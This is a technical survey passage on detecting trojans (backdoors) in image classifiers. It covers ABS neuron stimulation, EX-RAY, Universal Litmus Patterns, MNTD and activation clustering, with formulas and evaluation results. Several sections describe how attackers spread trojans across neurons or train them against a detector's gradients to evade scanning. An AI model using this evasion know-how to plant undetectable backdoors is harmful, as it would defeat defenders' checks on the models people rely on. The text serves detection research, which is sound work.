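Computing every piece exactly is too slow for large networks. A layer of $N$ neurons can create up to $N$ turning points, and so about $N$ pieces. Each neuron in the next layer can add a turning point within each piece, which makes about $N^2$ pieces, and after $k$ layers the worst case is $O(N^k)$. Three layers of 100 neurons could therefore produce a million pieces for a single neuron and image. Real networks have far fewer, but the exact algorithm still took hours on a ResNet, a common type of deep classifier.

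ABS therefore samples the function by running the rest of the network on selected values of $x$ and recording the outputs. Starting from the recorded activation, it moves up until each label's curve has kept a constant slope for several samples in a row, then takes exponentially larger steps to confirm that the curves stay straight. Moving down, it can stop at zero because activations are never negative.

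The spacing of the samples matters more. In the invented example, samples at 20, 50 and 80 would all give 0.1 and miss the peak. ABS takes extra samples wherever three neighbouring ones for any label are clearly not on a straight line. It also uses different sample points for different labels. The curves for "car" and "airplane" depend on the same intermediate neurons and tend to bend in the same places, so extra samples taken because of a bend in one curve can reveal a peak in the other. This makes a miss less likely, but a narrow enough peak can still fall between the samples.

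### Ranking the neurons

ABS now has to find the neurons that raise one label, and only that label, on every image. The lift of label $t$ on image $i$ is the highest point of the stimulation function minus the output that the network originally gave. For each neuron $n$ and label $t$, ABS takes the smallest lift over all images that do not already belong to $t$:

$$L_t(n) = \min_{i:\,y_i\neq t}\Big(\max_x Z_t^{(n,i)}(x) - Z_t^{(i)}\Big)$$

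Here $y_i$ is the true label of image $i$ and $Z_t^{(i)}$ is the original output. ABS then ranks the neurons by the gap between their largest and second-largest $L_t$.

In the paper's example, raising $\alpha$ from 20 to 70 gives "car" a lift of $1.2-0.1=1.1$ on the airplane picture. The table below adds two labels (deer and truck) and two benign neurons to show the ranking. All the lifts in the table except the 1.1 are invented.

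| Neuron | Lift of "car" on the airplane, deer and truck pictures | Smallest lift of "car" | Smallest lift of the next-best label | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$, compromised | 1.1, 1.0, 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| benign, responds to wheels | 1.6, 1.5, 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.4 (truck) | 0.1 |
| benign, depends on the picture | 1.8, 0.2, 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The wheel neuron has the largest lift but is ruled out because it raises "truck" almost as much as "car". The last neuron strongly affects two pictures but barely affects the deer, so taking the minimum across pictures removes it. Liu and colleagues show real cases of both kinds, including a benign neuron in a CIFAR-10 network that raised two labels by similar amounts.

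ABS keeps the ten neurons with the largest gaps and ignores the rest.

### From a neuron to a trigger

A benign neuron can also show a large gap, because ABS sets the activation directly, to a value that may not occur for any image. On a trojaned MNIST network, Liu and colleagues found a benign neuron and a compromised one with similar stimulation functions. When they ran the network on all their inputs, including the poisoned ones, the benign neuron's activation never exceeded 1.8, a level at which it had no effect on the output. A poisoned image drove the compromised neuron's activation to 10.4.

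The next step is therefore to look for a pattern of pixels that produces the high activation. ABS searches for a mask $m$ and a pattern, as Neural Cleanse does, but minimises a different quantity:

$$w_1\,d \;-\; w_2\,a \;+\; w_3\,\lVert m\rVert_1$$

where $a$ is the activation of the candidate neuron on the stamped image and $d$ is the change in the other neurons of its layer. A large penalty applies if the mask exceeds a maximum size that the user sets. The target label does not appear in this formula at all. If the neuron is compromised, exciting it should be enough to produce the label.

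The term $d$ keeps the search close to the conditions of the stimulation, in which the other neurons' activations stayed fixed. A benign neuron usually can't be excited under these conditions, because the pixels that excite it also excite others. For example, pixels that look like a wheel probably also excite neurons for round edges. Liu and colleagues call this confounding and argue that compromised neurons have much less of it, since the trigger has to work on top of any picture. This fits their measurements on NiN, one type of CIFAR-10 network, where the search raised compromised neurons by about 102 times their original activation and the other candidates by at most 7.6 times.

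For filters, ABS replaces the mask and pattern with a simple transformation of the whole picture. It computes the maximum, minimum and average of the pixels around each position and makes each new pixel a weighted mixture of these and the original pixel. The search adjusts the weights, which are the same for every picture, though the resulting changes differ. It penalises a low SSIM score, which measures how similar two images are, instead of the size of a mask. If this penalty is too strong, the search cannot change the picture enough to imitate the filter. On the NiN networks, setting it to ten times the default cut the average success rate of the reconstructed triggers from 98% to 25%. For patches, varying the penalty weights by a factor of 100 in either direction made no difference.

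ABS builds each trigger with 30% of the clean images and tests it on the rest. The trigger's score, abbreviated REASR, is the share of images that it sends to the target label. ABS also computes this score for 100 randomly chosen neurons in the same network and classifies the network as trojaned if a candidate's score is an outlier among them.

### What the evaluation measured

Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 trojaned and 144 clean networks, spanning seven architectures and six datasets, far more than earlier work on trojan detection. They trained 170 of the trojaned networks and took the other seven from earlier papers. The 170 drew on the same nine triggers (five patches, two faint perturbations and the two Instagram filters), so the test covered few kinds of trigger despite the number of networks. For CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs of GTSRB, they planted each patch and filter at three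 poisoning rates, 1%, 9% and 50%.

With one clean image per label, the reconstructed triggers scored 90% to 100% in nearly all cases. The lowest score was 77%, for a bomb-shaped trigger in an object detector for traffic signs. Many reconstructions closely resembled the real triggers, though some were in a different part of the image.

The paper summarises this as a detection rate of over 90% in most cases, but that figure is the average success rate of the reconstructed triggers, not the share of trojaned networks that ABS caught. Liu and colleagues report these scores instead of final verdicts because the verdicts depend on the settings. Their comparison with Neural Cleanse therefore sets ABS's average trigger success beside the share of networks that Neural Cleanse flagged. ABS was probably still much better on these networks, since Neural Cleanse found at most a third of the trojans when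 given one image per class, but the table doesn't show clearly how much better.

ABS raises false alarms when clean networks score as high as trojaned ones. The highest clean score was 33% to 65% on the GTSRB architectures and 5% to 38% on most of the other tasks. On two of the four CIFAR-10 architectures it reached 80%, while the lowest trojaned score was 90%, a gap of about one image because ABS used ten clean images in all. Only two of the 20 clean VGG networks scored 80%, and most were below 65%. The high scores came from natural features, again including deer antlers. No single threshold fits every task, because the trojaned traffic-sign detector scored 77%, lower than those clean CIFAR-10 networks.

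ABS needs at least one image per label. In the notes to the published code, lead author Liu says that using 50 images for CIFAR-10 instead of ten can make the results more stable. In the ABS paper, Liu and colleagues also tested the method without real images, using one synthetic image per label generated from the network itself. Three of 23 trojaned NiN networks then scored below 80%. They do not claim from this that ABS works without data in general.

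### Thirty downloaded networks

Liu and colleagues also scanned 30 networks from the Caffe model zoo, a public collection, without knowing whether any were trojaned. Half of the networks estimated a person's age group, and half classified people as male or female. ABS used one image per label, and the team tested the resulting triggers on 1,000 other images.

Two triggers scored above 85%. One made an age network assign 88.1% of the images to the group 25–32, which stands out because the other 14 age networks scored between 11% and 57%. The other made a gender network classify 85.9% of the images as female. That score does not stand out, because several other gender networks scored around 80% and it is easier to push images into one of two classes than into one of eight.

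The age network was also less accurate than the others, at 71.2% against an average of 75.3%. Liu and colleagues call it suspicious, or at least faulty. Nobody confirmed that it contained a trojan, and a strong natural feature could give the same result.

### Trojans that need several neurons

ABS changes one neuron at a time, so it works only if one neuron is enough to raise the target label's score. This was true of all the trojans in the evaluation. Trojaned networks had on average between two and eight compromised neurons among the ten candidates, depending on the task and architecture. A trigger reconstructed from any one of these neurons worked, and using all of them together did not produce better-looking triggers in 15 NiN networks.

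An attacker who knows about ABS can try to spread the trojan over more neurons. Liu and colleagues trained such networks on CIFAR-10 by adding a penalty during poisoning. One version penalised differences between the activations within a layer, so that no neuron would stand out. The others penalised the average or the largest difference between activations on clean and triggered images. ABS still detected all of these trojans, but it had to examine 40 candidates instead of ten. They generally stopped strengthening the penalty once accuracy on clean images had fallen by more than 3 percentage points, so the test is weak evidence of how ABS would perform against an attacker with a better method. Later attacks that spread the trojan over many neurons have evaded ABS.

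The obvious fix is to stimulate groups of neurons. This requires little change to the code, but a layer of 1,000 neurons contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. ABS would need a way to guess which neurons work together, which Liu and colleagues leave to future work. *One-Pixel Signature* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2020) lists the assumption about interacting neurons as one of the method's main restrictions.

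### Several triggers, weaker triggers and larger ones

The argument for compromised neurons also assumes that each target label has one trigger. Training can represent a pattern as one feature if it appears in every poisoned picture. But if the attacker uses several patterns, or a combination that works only when all its parts are present, the trigger may not correspond to any single neuron. Liu and colleagues excluded combinations of triggers from their attack model and did not test them.

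ABS also assumes that the trigger works on almost any input, although an attacker might be satisfied with 80%. It ranks each neuron by its smallest lift across images, so one image on which the neuron has no effect is enough to push it down the list.

In a composite attack, the trigger is not a fixed pattern. For example, the attacker trains a face-recognition network to give the target label when two particular people appear together. Any pictures of the two will work, so the trigger is large and varies from image to image. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports that the attack's inventors found neither ABS nor Neural Cleanse could detect it, because a search that allows triggers of that size finds them in clean networks too. In *EX-RAY*'s own test on CIFAR-10, a version of ABS that could use up to 600 of an image's 1,024 pixels flagged all five trojaned networks and all 20 clean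 ones.

The size limit also matters for ordinary patches. The ABS paper describes the method as independent of trigger size, and in its CIFAR-10 test the reconstructed triggers scored at least 85% whenever the limit was at least as large as the real trigger. With the limit at 6% of the image, as in the main experiments, ABS still scored 100% for a trigger covering 10%, but only 33% for one covering 14%. A defender who does not know the trigger's size would want a high limit, but on the 552 clean networks in TrojAI's second round, false alarms rose steadily with the limit, to more than 400 at 3,200 pixels. The real patch triggers in that round measured between 85 and 3,200 pixels, so a limit high enough to include them all would flag most of the clean networks.

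### Triggers for chosen classes

ABS also assumes a universal trigger. If the trigger works only on pictures of horses, stimulating the compromised neuron may raise the target label's score on horses but not on cats, so the smallest lift is close to zero.

Liu and colleagues tested ABS on this kind of trojan by planting ten triggers in a CIFAR-10 ResNet, each of which made the network classify images of one class as the next class in the list. They gave ABS five additional images per class. ABS found nine of the ten triggers and missed the one that made the network classify horses as ships. But in a clean network it also produced a trigger for the label "deer" with a score of 100%, again shaped like antlers. A trigger that only has to work on images of one class is easier to find, whether or not anyone planted it. The test also favored ABS because finding any one of the ten triggers would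 be enough to flag the network, and most attackers would plant fewer.

### Cost and the early choice of neurons

ABS reconstructs triggers for ten neurons instead of for every label, so its running time depends less on the number of labels than Neural Cleanse's does. For a NiN network, ABS took 115 seconds on CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, and 234 seconds on GTSRB, which has 43. Neural Cleanse took 330 seconds on the first and more than four hours on the second. The running time of ABS depends mainly on the size of the network.

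A rough calculation shows why. A fully connected network with $k$ layers of $N$ neurons has $kN$ neurons to stimulate. Each trial has to run through the layers that follow, about $k/2$ on average, and each of those has $N^2$ weights. One trial for every neuron therefore takes about

$$kN \cdot \frac{k}{2} \cdot N^2 = \frac{k^2N^3}{2}$$

multiplications per image. Doubling the depth makes this four times as large, and doubling the width makes it eight times as large. Sampling avoids the exponential growth of the exact method, but ABS still has to visit every neuron. On VGG-Face, a face-recognition network with millions of neurons, the stimulation took five hours and the reconstruction of triggers only five minutes. On ResNet110, which has 110 fairly narrow layers, reconstruction took longer than stimulation (1,000 seconds against 270 on CIFAR-10), because every step of the search has to pass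 through all the layers.

ABS also cannot revise its choice of ten candidates. If the compromised neuron is not among them, ABS spends the rest of its time on benign neurons. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from TrojAI's first round in which the compromised neuron ranked 134th and ABS failed to reconstruct the trigger. A large network has more benign neurons that could outrank the compromised one, and some of them will have high peaks at activations that no image produces.

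Extending the list adds a lot of running time. Ten candidates on ResNet110 took 1,000 seconds, so 134 would take nearly four hours at the same rate. TrojAI's first round allowed 24 hours for 100 networks, or about 14 minutes each.

However, Shen and colleagues also ran ABS on ImageNet networks with 1,000 classes, and it classified all of them correctly, so size alone does not make it fail. In one group, half of the networks contained universal trojans planted by neuron hijacking, which suits ABS because it deliberately concentrates the trojan in a few neurons. Each scan in this group took about 80 minutes. The other group included source-specific trojans, and each scan took four and a half days.

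### The version entered in TrojAI

The ABS that competed in TrojAI's first four rounds differs from the published method. Liu notes that its trigger search directly raises the target label's logit as well as exciting the candidate neuron. *EX-RAY* describes this version as searching for a small patch that moves all the images of one class to another, and using neuron stimulation mainly to decide which target labels are worth trying. This makes it closer to Neural Cleanse with a shortlist of labels. The change should make the method less dependent on finding a single neuron that controls the trojan, but it still misses a trojan if the target label isn't on the shortlist.

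It also makes natural features a bigger problem, because the search can now use any features that produce the target label. TrojAI's images show artificial traffic signs in front of street scenes, and some classes look very similar. In one clean network, two classes were blue octagons that differed only in a small central symbol. ABS found a small patch that resembled the symbol and changed the network's prediction from one class to the other, so it reported a trojan.

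The team added a further step, EX-RAY, to remove such cases. PurduePAML's *Exray*, the code repository for that method, identifies the competition entry as a combination of the two. EX-RAY takes the images of the source class and of the target class and finds the smallest set of internal features that separates them. Swapping the values of these features between the two classes must swap the network's answers in both directions. It then does the same for the source images with and without the reconstructed trigger. If $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the two sets, written as lists of numbers between 0 and 1, the trigger counts as natural when

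$$\sum \min(M_1, M_2) \;>\; \beta\,\min\Big(\sum M_1,\; \sum M_2\Big)$$

where $\beta$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. If one set has ten features, the other has eight and they share seven, the trigger is natural for any $\beta$ below 7/8. A patch that looks like the central symbol changes the same features that distinguish the two octagons, while a planted purple polygon mostly changes others. Because the two sets can differ by chance, EX-RAY also accepts a trigger as natural if each set can do the other's job on at least about 80% of the images.

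On the second-round networks with patch triggers, ABS alone caught 254 of 276 trojaned networks but flagged 218 of 552 clean ones. Adding EX-RAY reduced the false alarms to 19 but also reduced the detections to 198. Some planted triggers look like a natural difference between the classes. In one network that EX-RAY wrongly cleared, the trigger was a red polygon, and the source and target signs differed mainly in whether their border was red or white.

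False alarms were most common in the fourth round, where ABS alone flagged 355 of 504 clean networks when searching for patches. Liu and colleagues attribute this to EX-RAY having fewer clean images in that round, two to five per class instead of 10 to 20, which made it very easy to find a meaningless pattern that caused all of them to be misclassified. In 2019, ABS had separated most trojaned networks from clean ones with only one image per class, but those classes looked less alike.

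## Universal Litmus Patterns: learning test images from many labelled models

Neural Cleanse and ABS each rely on an assumption about what a trojan looks like, which natural features such as antlers can also satisfy. Universal Litmus Patterns (ULP), which Kolouri and colleagues published in 2019, instead learns to tell clean networks from trojaned ones using many examples of both. It feeds a few artificial images to a network and classifies the network by its outputs.

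### Training the images and the classifier together

Suppose the defender has $N$ networks $f_1,\dots,f_N$ for the same task, each with $K$ classes. The label $c_n$ is 1 if network $n$ is trojaned and 0 if it is clean. The defender wants to find $M$ images $z_1,\dots,z_M$, the litmus patterns, and a binary classifier $h$. Each pattern produces $K$ logits in each network. With ten patterns and ten classes, a network is therefore represented by 100 numbers, from which $h$ computes the probability that it is trojaned. Write $v_n$ for the list of all $KM$ logits that network $n$ gives for the patterns. Kolouri and colleagues solve

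$$\min_{z_1,\dots,z_M,\;h}\;\Big[\,\sum_{n} \ell\big(h(v_n),\,c_n\big) + \lambda \sum_{m} \mathrm{TV}(z_m)\Big], \qquad v_n = \big[f_n(z_1),\dots,f_n(z_M)\big]$$

The loss $\ell$ is small when $h$ gives trojaned networks a high probability and clean ones a low probability. Pooling the logits here means joining them into one list, $v_n$. Taking the maximum or the average over the patterns would leave only $K$ numbers, but neither worked better. The classifier $h$ only computes weighted sums of the numbers in $v_n$, using learned weights, and converts the sums into probabilities.

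The last term, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps the patterns smooth. $\mathrm{TV}(z)$ is the total variation of a pattern, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. It is zero for a plain grey image and high for a speckled one.

Training starts with arbitrary patterns. Each step runs the patterns through some of the networks, applies $h$ to the logits and computes the loss. The gradient then passes back through $h$ and the networks to the pixels of the patterns. Training updates the pixels and the weights of $h$ but not the networks' weights. Kolouri and colleagues also switched off random neurons in the networks during training, so that the patterns would depend less on the details of one architecture.

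The ULP paper suggests that the method works because a trojaned network has learned the trigger as a key feature of the target class and responds to it almost anywhere in the image. Training turns each pattern into a collage of many trigger-like shapes, and one of them will probably raise the target label's logit. The paper offers this as an untested intuition. If it is right, the method should have trouble with triggers that don't resemble any in the training collection.

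Testing a new network is much simpler. The defender runs the $M$ patterns through it and applies $h$ to the logits, which took 10 to 20 milliseconds per network in the original experiments. This requires no gradients and no search over labels. The defender could test an online service the same way if the service returned its logits, but not if it returned only the predicted class.

### The original experiments

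Kolouri and colleagues drew 20 small triggers by hand, 7×7 pixels for Tiny-ImageNet (64×64-pixel photographs in 200 classes) and 5×5 for the other datasets. They used ten in the training networks and the other ten in the test networks. Each trojaned network had one trigger, which made it classify images of one source class as one target class. For GTSRB and Tiny-ImageNet, the test networks also used new pairs of source and target classes.

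The table gives the AUROCs. The "random noise" column shows the best result from one, five or ten images of random pixels, with a classifier trained on the logits in the same way.

| Dataset and architecture | Networks, training and test | ULP, 1 pattern | ULP, 5 patterns | ULP, 10 patterns | Random noise | Simplified Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, VGG type | 1,800 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
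| CIFAR-10, VGG type | 1,000 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| GTSRB, VGG type | 2,000 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| GTSRB, ResNet18 type | 2,000 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.58 | not run |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet type | 2,000 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.61 | not run |

One pattern was usually too few, and going from five to ten made little difference. The method recognised triggers it was not trained on, but these were the same size as the training triggers and came from the same set of drawings, so this was a fairly easy test of generalisation.

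Most of the trojans were also strong, trained with a 50% ratio of poisoned to clean images. On MNIST, Kolouri and colleagues lowered this ratio in steps to 1%. ULP with five patterns stayed above 95%, while random noise fell to almost 60%.

At the default ratio, random noise images detected trojans surprisingly well on MNIST, evidently because the trojan changed these networks so much that even their responses to meaningless images revealed it. Using more noise images made detection worse (0.94 with one, 0.86 with ten), perhaps because the classifier then had more irrelevant numbers to fit. On the other datasets, noise was not much better than guessing, so most of ULP's success there came from optimising the patterns.

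Pixel noise may be a weak comparison, however. *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning* (Kahana, Horwitz and colleagues, 2024) studied the same design on tasks unrelated to trojans. In one task, each network stored a single picture of a piece of clothing, and the classifier had to identify the type of clothing from the network's outputs. It was right 80.8% of the time with 128 learned inputs and 85.6% with 128 random ones. Kahana and colleagues suspect that the learned inputs overfit to accidents of the training networks. ULP could have the same problem, since ten patterns the size of an MNIST digit have 7,840 adjustable pixels and Kolouri and colleagues trained them on 900 networks. None of these papers compared litmus patterns with structured random images, such as overlapping shapes.

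The comparison used a simplified version of Neural Cleanse that took the trigger's size as given and scored each network by the loss of its most successful pair of classes, without an anomaly index. The scores in the table therefore don't show how the published Neural Cleanse would have done on these networks.

ULP tested an MNIST network in 10 milliseconds, while the simplified Neural Cleanse took about three minutes. For a GTSRB network, ULP took 20 milliseconds and the simplified Neural Cleanse took 30 minutes, 90,000 times as long. These times exclude the long training phase that ULP needs and Neural Cleanse does not.

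### Other architectures and other trigger sizes

Each row of the table covers networks with the same architecture. To test the patterns on other architectures, Kolouri and colleagues trained 600 VGG-type and 400 ResNet-type networks on GTSRB, all with random depths and layer widths. Patterns trained on a single VGG or ResNet architecture also worked on the random variants of the same type, and on the other type with some loss of sensitivity. Kolouri and colleagues recommend training the patterns on the type of network one wants to test.

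They also changed the trigger size. Patterns trained on networks with 7×7 triggers scored 0.83 on networks with 5×5 triggers, and the reverse test gave 0.80. When the sizes matched, five patterns scored 0.88 or 0.96 on GTSRB, depending on the architecture. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a survey, objects that ULP implicitly assumes a known trigger size. This objection is too strong for a two-pixel difference, but the drop is large enough to suggest that ULP could miss a trigger covering a quarter of the image.

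### MNTD: random triggers in the training networks

The obvious remedy is to train on more kinds of trigger. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) does this with Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), the other well-known meta-classifier that queries networks. Much like ULP, MNTD optimises a small set of inputs (ten in the experiments) together with a classifier, but its classifier is a two-layer neural network.

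The main difference is in how the defender makes the trojaned training networks, which Xu and colleagues call shadow models. For each one, a procedure called jumbo learning draws a random trigger and stamps it on images by the formula

$$x' = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\big((1-\alpha)\,t + \alpha\,x\big)$$

Here $m$ is the mask, $t$ is a pattern of random pixels and $\alpha$ is the trigger's transparency. A small mask with $\alpha=0$ produces an opaque patch, while a mask that covers the whole image with $\alpha=0.9$ produces a faint overlay. The procedure also chooses the target label and the share of poisoned data (from 5% to 50%) at random.

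Xu and colleagues trained 2,048 clean and 2,048 trojaned shadow models per task. They assumed that the defender has only 2% as much data as the original training set, so the shadow models were less accurate than the networks under test (39% against 61% on CIFAR-10). The meta-classifier apparently did not need accurate shadow models to learn the traces of a trojan. Its AUROC was 0.92 for patches and 0.95 for blended triggers on CIFAR-10, and above 0.99 for both on MNIST.

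MNTD also detected trojans with triggers outside its training distribution. Xu and colleagues tested shapes such as a heart, an apple and a diagonal line, all of which change many more pixels than the 5×5 patches used in training. The AUROCs were 0.97 or higher on MNIST and between 0.89 and 0.98 on CIFAR-10. They were about 0.99 or higher on networks trojaned by neuron hijacking.

This performance depended on the trojaned shadow models. A version trained only on clean networks, which flags whatever looks different from them, had an AUROC of 0.62 on MNIST patches and did no better than chance on MNIST's blended triggers. Using random inputs instead of tuned ones lowered the AUROC by up to 30 percentage points.

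ULP works on images, but Xu and colleagues also adapted MNTD to spoken commands, electricity records and film reviews. Of these, it scored lowest on the film reviews, at 0.89. Gradient steps cannot adjust words, so for text the defender must be able to bypass the word-embedding layer and feed numbers directly into the next one.

### The cost of the labelled networks

Training one MNIST shadow model took Xu and colleagues about 12 seconds, and training the meta-classifier took 125. With 4,096 shadow models, the preparation takes nearly 14 hours:

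$$4096 \times 12\ \text{s} + 125\ \text{s} = 49{,}277\ \text{s}$$

Testing a network then takes 2.6 milliseconds. In the same experiment, Neural Cleanse took 57 seconds per network and needed no preparation. A defender would therefore have to test about 860 MNIST networks before MNTD saved any time. MNTD could suit a website that screens every model its users upload, but Neural Cleanse would be faster for a company that has downloaded a single network.

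Xu and colleagues report that 128 clean and 128 trojaned shadow models give good results, which would cut the preparation to less than an hour for MNIST networks, which are very small. In *ArcGen* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), training a network took 15 minutes on average, and training the 1,536 networks for one dataset took 48 hours on eight graphics processors. Training the ULP patterns and classifier on the finished networks took another 5.8 hours, compared with half an hour for MNTD.

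ULP's reported speed therefore depends on whether the timing includes training. Shen and colleagues list 0.1 seconds per network, whereas Hossain and Oates (2024), in *Advancing Security in AI Systems*, list 2,514 seconds on MNIST. The longer time probably includes their 500 epochs of training (passes through the training networks).

Published collections of labelled networks, such as TrojAI's, remove the need to train new ones, but they help only if the network under test resembles those in the collection. Classifiers trained directly on weights also need labelled networks.

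### Why the classes have to match

A trained ULP detector accepts only networks that have exactly $K$ classes and take inputs the same size as its patterns, since $h$ has one set of weights for each of the $KM$ logits. Changing from 10 classes to 43 means building a new collection of networks and training the detector again. Yang and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem for their own method too.

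The order of the classes can matter too. Suppose $h$ has learned that a high third logit on the fifth pattern is suspicious. If the third class is a stop sign in one network and a yield sign in another, the same logit means different things. The classes varied in this way in TrojAI's first round. Shen and colleagues trained ULP on 500 of these networks and got an AUROC of only 0.59 on 100 others. They suggest two reasons, the varying classes and overfitting, which they attribute to TrojAI's triggers having few features in common. ULP's cross-entropy was 1.18, worse than the 0.69 from always answering 0.5, so the detector was often confident and wrong, as one would expect from overfitting. Shen and colleagues did not run ULP on the later rounds because it could not handle networks with varying structures.

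### Generalisation in research from 2025 and 2026

*Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) criticises both ULP and MNTD for failing to generalise to new attacks. Tests by Yang and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar architectures are often a bigger problem than unfamiliar triggers. On MNIST, they used an attack absent from the detectors' training, which lays wavy stripes over the whole image. On the two familiar architectures they report, MNTD still scored 0.93 and 0.98, and ULP 0.77 and 0.83. On three unfamiliar architectures, MNTD scored 0.69 to 0.82 and ULP 0.42 to 0.76.

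In their main experiment, they trained each detector on three architectures (a simple network, SENet18 and ResNet18), with 256 clean and 256 trojaned networks of each. They then tested it on those three and on MobileNetV2, ShuffleNetV2 and EfficientNetB0. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC for patch triggers in each group of architectures. ArcGen is the method Yang and colleagues propose.

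| Dataset | ULP, familiar | ULP, new | MNTD, familiar | MNTD, new | ArcGen, familiar | ArcGen, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.81–0.91 | 0.53–0.81 | 0.80–0.88 | 0.58–0.82 | 0.83–0.91 | 0.79–0.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.55–0.78 | 0.51–0.52 | 0.68–0.71 | 0.52–0.58 | 0.92–0.94 | 0.75–0.88 |
| GTSRB | 0.64–0.92 | 0.32–0.60 | 0.87–0.97 | 0.52–0.57 | 0.96–0.99 | 0.62–0.94 |

On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, ULP and MNTD were close to guessing on new architectures. ULP's 0.32 on GTSRB's EfficientNetB0 networks is worse than guessing, because ULP mostly gave the clean networks higher scores than the trojaned ones. Reversing the verdicts would help only a defender who knew in advance that the order was wrong.

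ULP's scores on familiar CIFAR-10 networks are also far below the 1.00 in the original paper. The task was harder because one set of patterns had to work on three architectures and the training triggers varied in size and transparency. The uniformity of the original paper's networks probably explains much of its result.

Xu and colleagues had reported better transfer for MNTD. Using classifiers of cat and dog photographs with six architectures, they trained MNTD on five architectures at a time, and it scored between 0.81 and 0.90 on the sixth. These figures are imprecise because they tested only 32 networks per architecture, but training on five architectures instead of three may also improve transfer. The choice of architectures matters too. When Yang and colleagues replaced the simple network in the GTSRB training set with MobileNetV2, the scores on ShuffleNetV2 rose from 0.60 to 0.81 for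 ULP and from 0.52 to 0.82 for MNTD. Defenders who don't know the architecture of the network under test can't know whether they chose well.

Yang and colleagues attribute the failures to differences in the outputs that different architectures give for the same inputs. These differences occur even when all the networks are clean, and can be larger than the effect of a trojan. ArcGen therefore passes the outputs through two extra layers before classifying them. A second classifier predicts the architecture from the result, and training adjusts the inputs and the extra layers to make that prediction fail. Training also makes the results more similar for networks that have the same trigger and target label but different architectures. ArcGen improved detection on almost every new architecture, although EfficientNetB0 on GTSRB reached only 0.62.

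New classes also make detection harder, even when the number of classes stays the same. Yang and colleagues trained detectors on networks for ten ImageNet classes and tested them on networks for ten others. Across all architectures, MNTD reached an AUROC of 0.63 on patch triggers and ArcGen reached 0.76.

MNTD can fail on networks trained in a different way. *TrojanDec* (2025) applied it to encoders, which learn from unlabelled pictures to produce general-purpose features for training a classifier later. MNTD's detection accuracy on trojaned encoders was between 50.5% and 55.7%. Reese and colleagues describe a similar pattern across TrojAI's detectors, where methods that worked on images often failed on language and the teams had to do significant work to adapt them.

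### Attackers who know the patterns

An attacker with a copy of the detector can train a trojaned network to evade it. The attacker adds a term to the network's training loss that penalises a "trojaned" classification, and computes gradients through the detector as the defender did. Kolouri and colleagues found that such networks got past ULP. The networks' logits still differed from those of both clean and ordinary trojaned networks, so a more complex classifier might catch them, but the attacker could then train against that classifier too.

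Xu and colleagues got the same result with MNTD and proposed a defence. The defender gives the meta-classifier random weights, keeps them secret and tunes only the inputs. The shadow models can be reused, so drawing new weights for each batch of networks takes little compute. An attacker can still train a network to pass their own random meta-classifier, in the hope that it also passes the defender's. Against this attack the AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.97, depending on the task and trigger type, and was lowest for blended triggers on CIFAR-10.

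## Activation clustering: splitting each class of the training data in two

Activation clustering, which Chen and colleagues published in 2018, looks for poisoned samples in a network's training data, whereas Neural Cleanse, ABS and Universal Litmus Patterns examine the trained network.

Suppose an attacker adds pictures of stop signs bearing a Post-it note to the training data and labels them as speed-limit signs. The trained network gives these pictures the same label as real speed-limit signs, but it uses the features of a stop sign and the note to classify the poisoned pictures, and the features of a speed-limit sign to classify the real ones. Chen and colleagues expected this difference to appear in the activations of the last hidden layer, which the network converts into its final scores. When they plotted these activations in three dimensions, the poisoned and genuine members of each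 attacked class formed two separate groups, while a class of film reviews without poison formed only one.

### From activations to two clusters

The defender first trains a network on all the suspect data, so that the network learns the trojan if there is one. The defender then runs every training sample through the network and records the activations of the last hidden layer. On MNIST, detection was better with this layer alone than with earlier layers added, probably because early layers respond to simple features such as edges, which have little to do with the poison. Next, the defender groups the samples by label and treats each class separately.

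A hidden layer can have thousands of neurons, and distances between points become less informative as dimensions are added. The method therefore reduces each list of activations to about ten numbers using independent component analysis (ICA), which describes the data as a mixture of a few signals that are as statistically independent as possible. Chen and colleagues found that ICA worked better than the more common principal component analysis, and that six, ten or fourteen components gave roughly equal results.

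Finally, k-means with $k=2$ divides each class into two clusters. The algorithm starts with two centres, assigns every sample to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its samples, and repeats this until the assignments stop changing. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), a recent defence that uses activation clustering as one component, writes the goal as finding the clusters $C_1$ and $C_2$ that minimise

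$$\sum_{k\in\{1,2\}}\;\sum_{a_j\in C_k}\lVert a_j-\mu_k\rVert^2$$

where $a_j$ is the list of activations for sample $j$ and $\mu_k$ is the average of cluster $k$.

Some later papers reverse the last two steps. Hossain and Oates describe k-means followed by ICA, and so does *DeBUGCN* (2025), which proposes another trojan detector. The original algorithm reduces the dimensions first, as does the published implementation described in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018). The order matters because reducing the dimensions after clustering cannot change which samples are in which cluster. A baseline that followed the reversed description would cluster in the full space, which the reduction is meant to avoid.

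### Three ways to decide whether a cluster is poison

K-means with k = 2 splits every class into two clusters, even a clean one. Deciding whether a class is poisoned therefore requires a second step, for which Chen and colleagues propose three rules.

Exclusionary reclassification removes a suspect cluster, trains a new network on the remaining data and uses it to classify the removed samples. The new network should mostly give genuine samples the label they already have. It should mostly assign poisoned samples to their original class, because it was trained without the trigger. The score is $l/p$, where $l$ is the number of samples classified as their own label and $p$ is the number classified as the most common other class. Suppose the cluster contains 150 pictures labelled as speed limits, and the new network classifies 6 as speed limits and 140 as stop signs. The score is 6/140, or about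 0.04, which is below the default threshold of 1, so the cluster is classed as poisoned. The defender also learns that the pictures came from the stop sign class.

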